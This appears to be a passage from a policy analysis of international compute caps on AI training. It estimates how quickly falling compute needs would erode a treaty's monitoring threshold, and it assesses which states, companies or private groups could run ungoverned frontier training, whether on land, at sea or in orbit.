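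| Yearly fall in compute | 5,000 H100s | 750 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (low end in *The Closing Window*) | 2.7 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 6-fold (*From AGI to ASI*) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's average) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The last column shows the cluster size above which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring. Even at the slowest rate, a cluster of that size would match the compute used in today's record training run within eight years.

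The table assumes that better algorithms help small clusters as much as large ones, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), from MIT FutureTech, found that much of the measured progress comes from innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. According to the researchers' summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the innovations that help at every scale together save less than tenfold, under 10% of the total improvement. If so, a group with 750 chips would gain much less from published research than a frontier company would.

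*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the same finding. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their budgets kept growing. If a treaty succeeded in capping compute for years, they might work on improving small runs instead, as university laboratories already do. The cap could therefore speed up research that makes it less effective.

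Today a major power is the most likely of the five actors to complete an ungoverned frontier run, followed by a launching company or established developer that its government leaves alone. A private group is the least likely. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell a hundredfold, the private group would rise the most in this ranking, but it would no longer need a platform. Its 750 H100s would draw 1.1 to 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a hospital, and would fit in an ordinary building in a city with cheap power. A small state selling flags would lose most of its customers for the same reason.

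### What is possible now and what needs a government's consent

A major power could already run undeclared compute on its own territory, as could a developer with a willing host government. Putting the reference cluster on a ship appears technically possible today, since floating power plants of the right size exist and one oil tanker could carry the fuel, though nobody has built a floating data center nearly that large. A state might be able to put the cluster on the seabed at a high price. Ungoverned training by a private group would result from a failure to enforce chip controls, while training by a major power in breach of a treaty would result from a failure to detect the cheating in time.

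Frontier training in orbit could happen in the 2030s at the earliest. It would need cheap, frequent launches, and either much faster links between satellites or training methods that nobody has publicly shown to work at full scale. Volunteers training models together over the internet are also unlikely to catch up with the frontier before then.

In each of the other cases, some government could block the run. A launching company needs its home government's licences, a lenient registry works only while larger states tolerate it, and a developer that moves offshore remains within reach of the country it left. If a frontier run went ahead in one of these ways against other countries' wishes, it would be because a government that could have stopped it chose not to or waited too long. Britain took more than three years to act against the radio ships, and in that time the reference cluster could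 finish six record runs.
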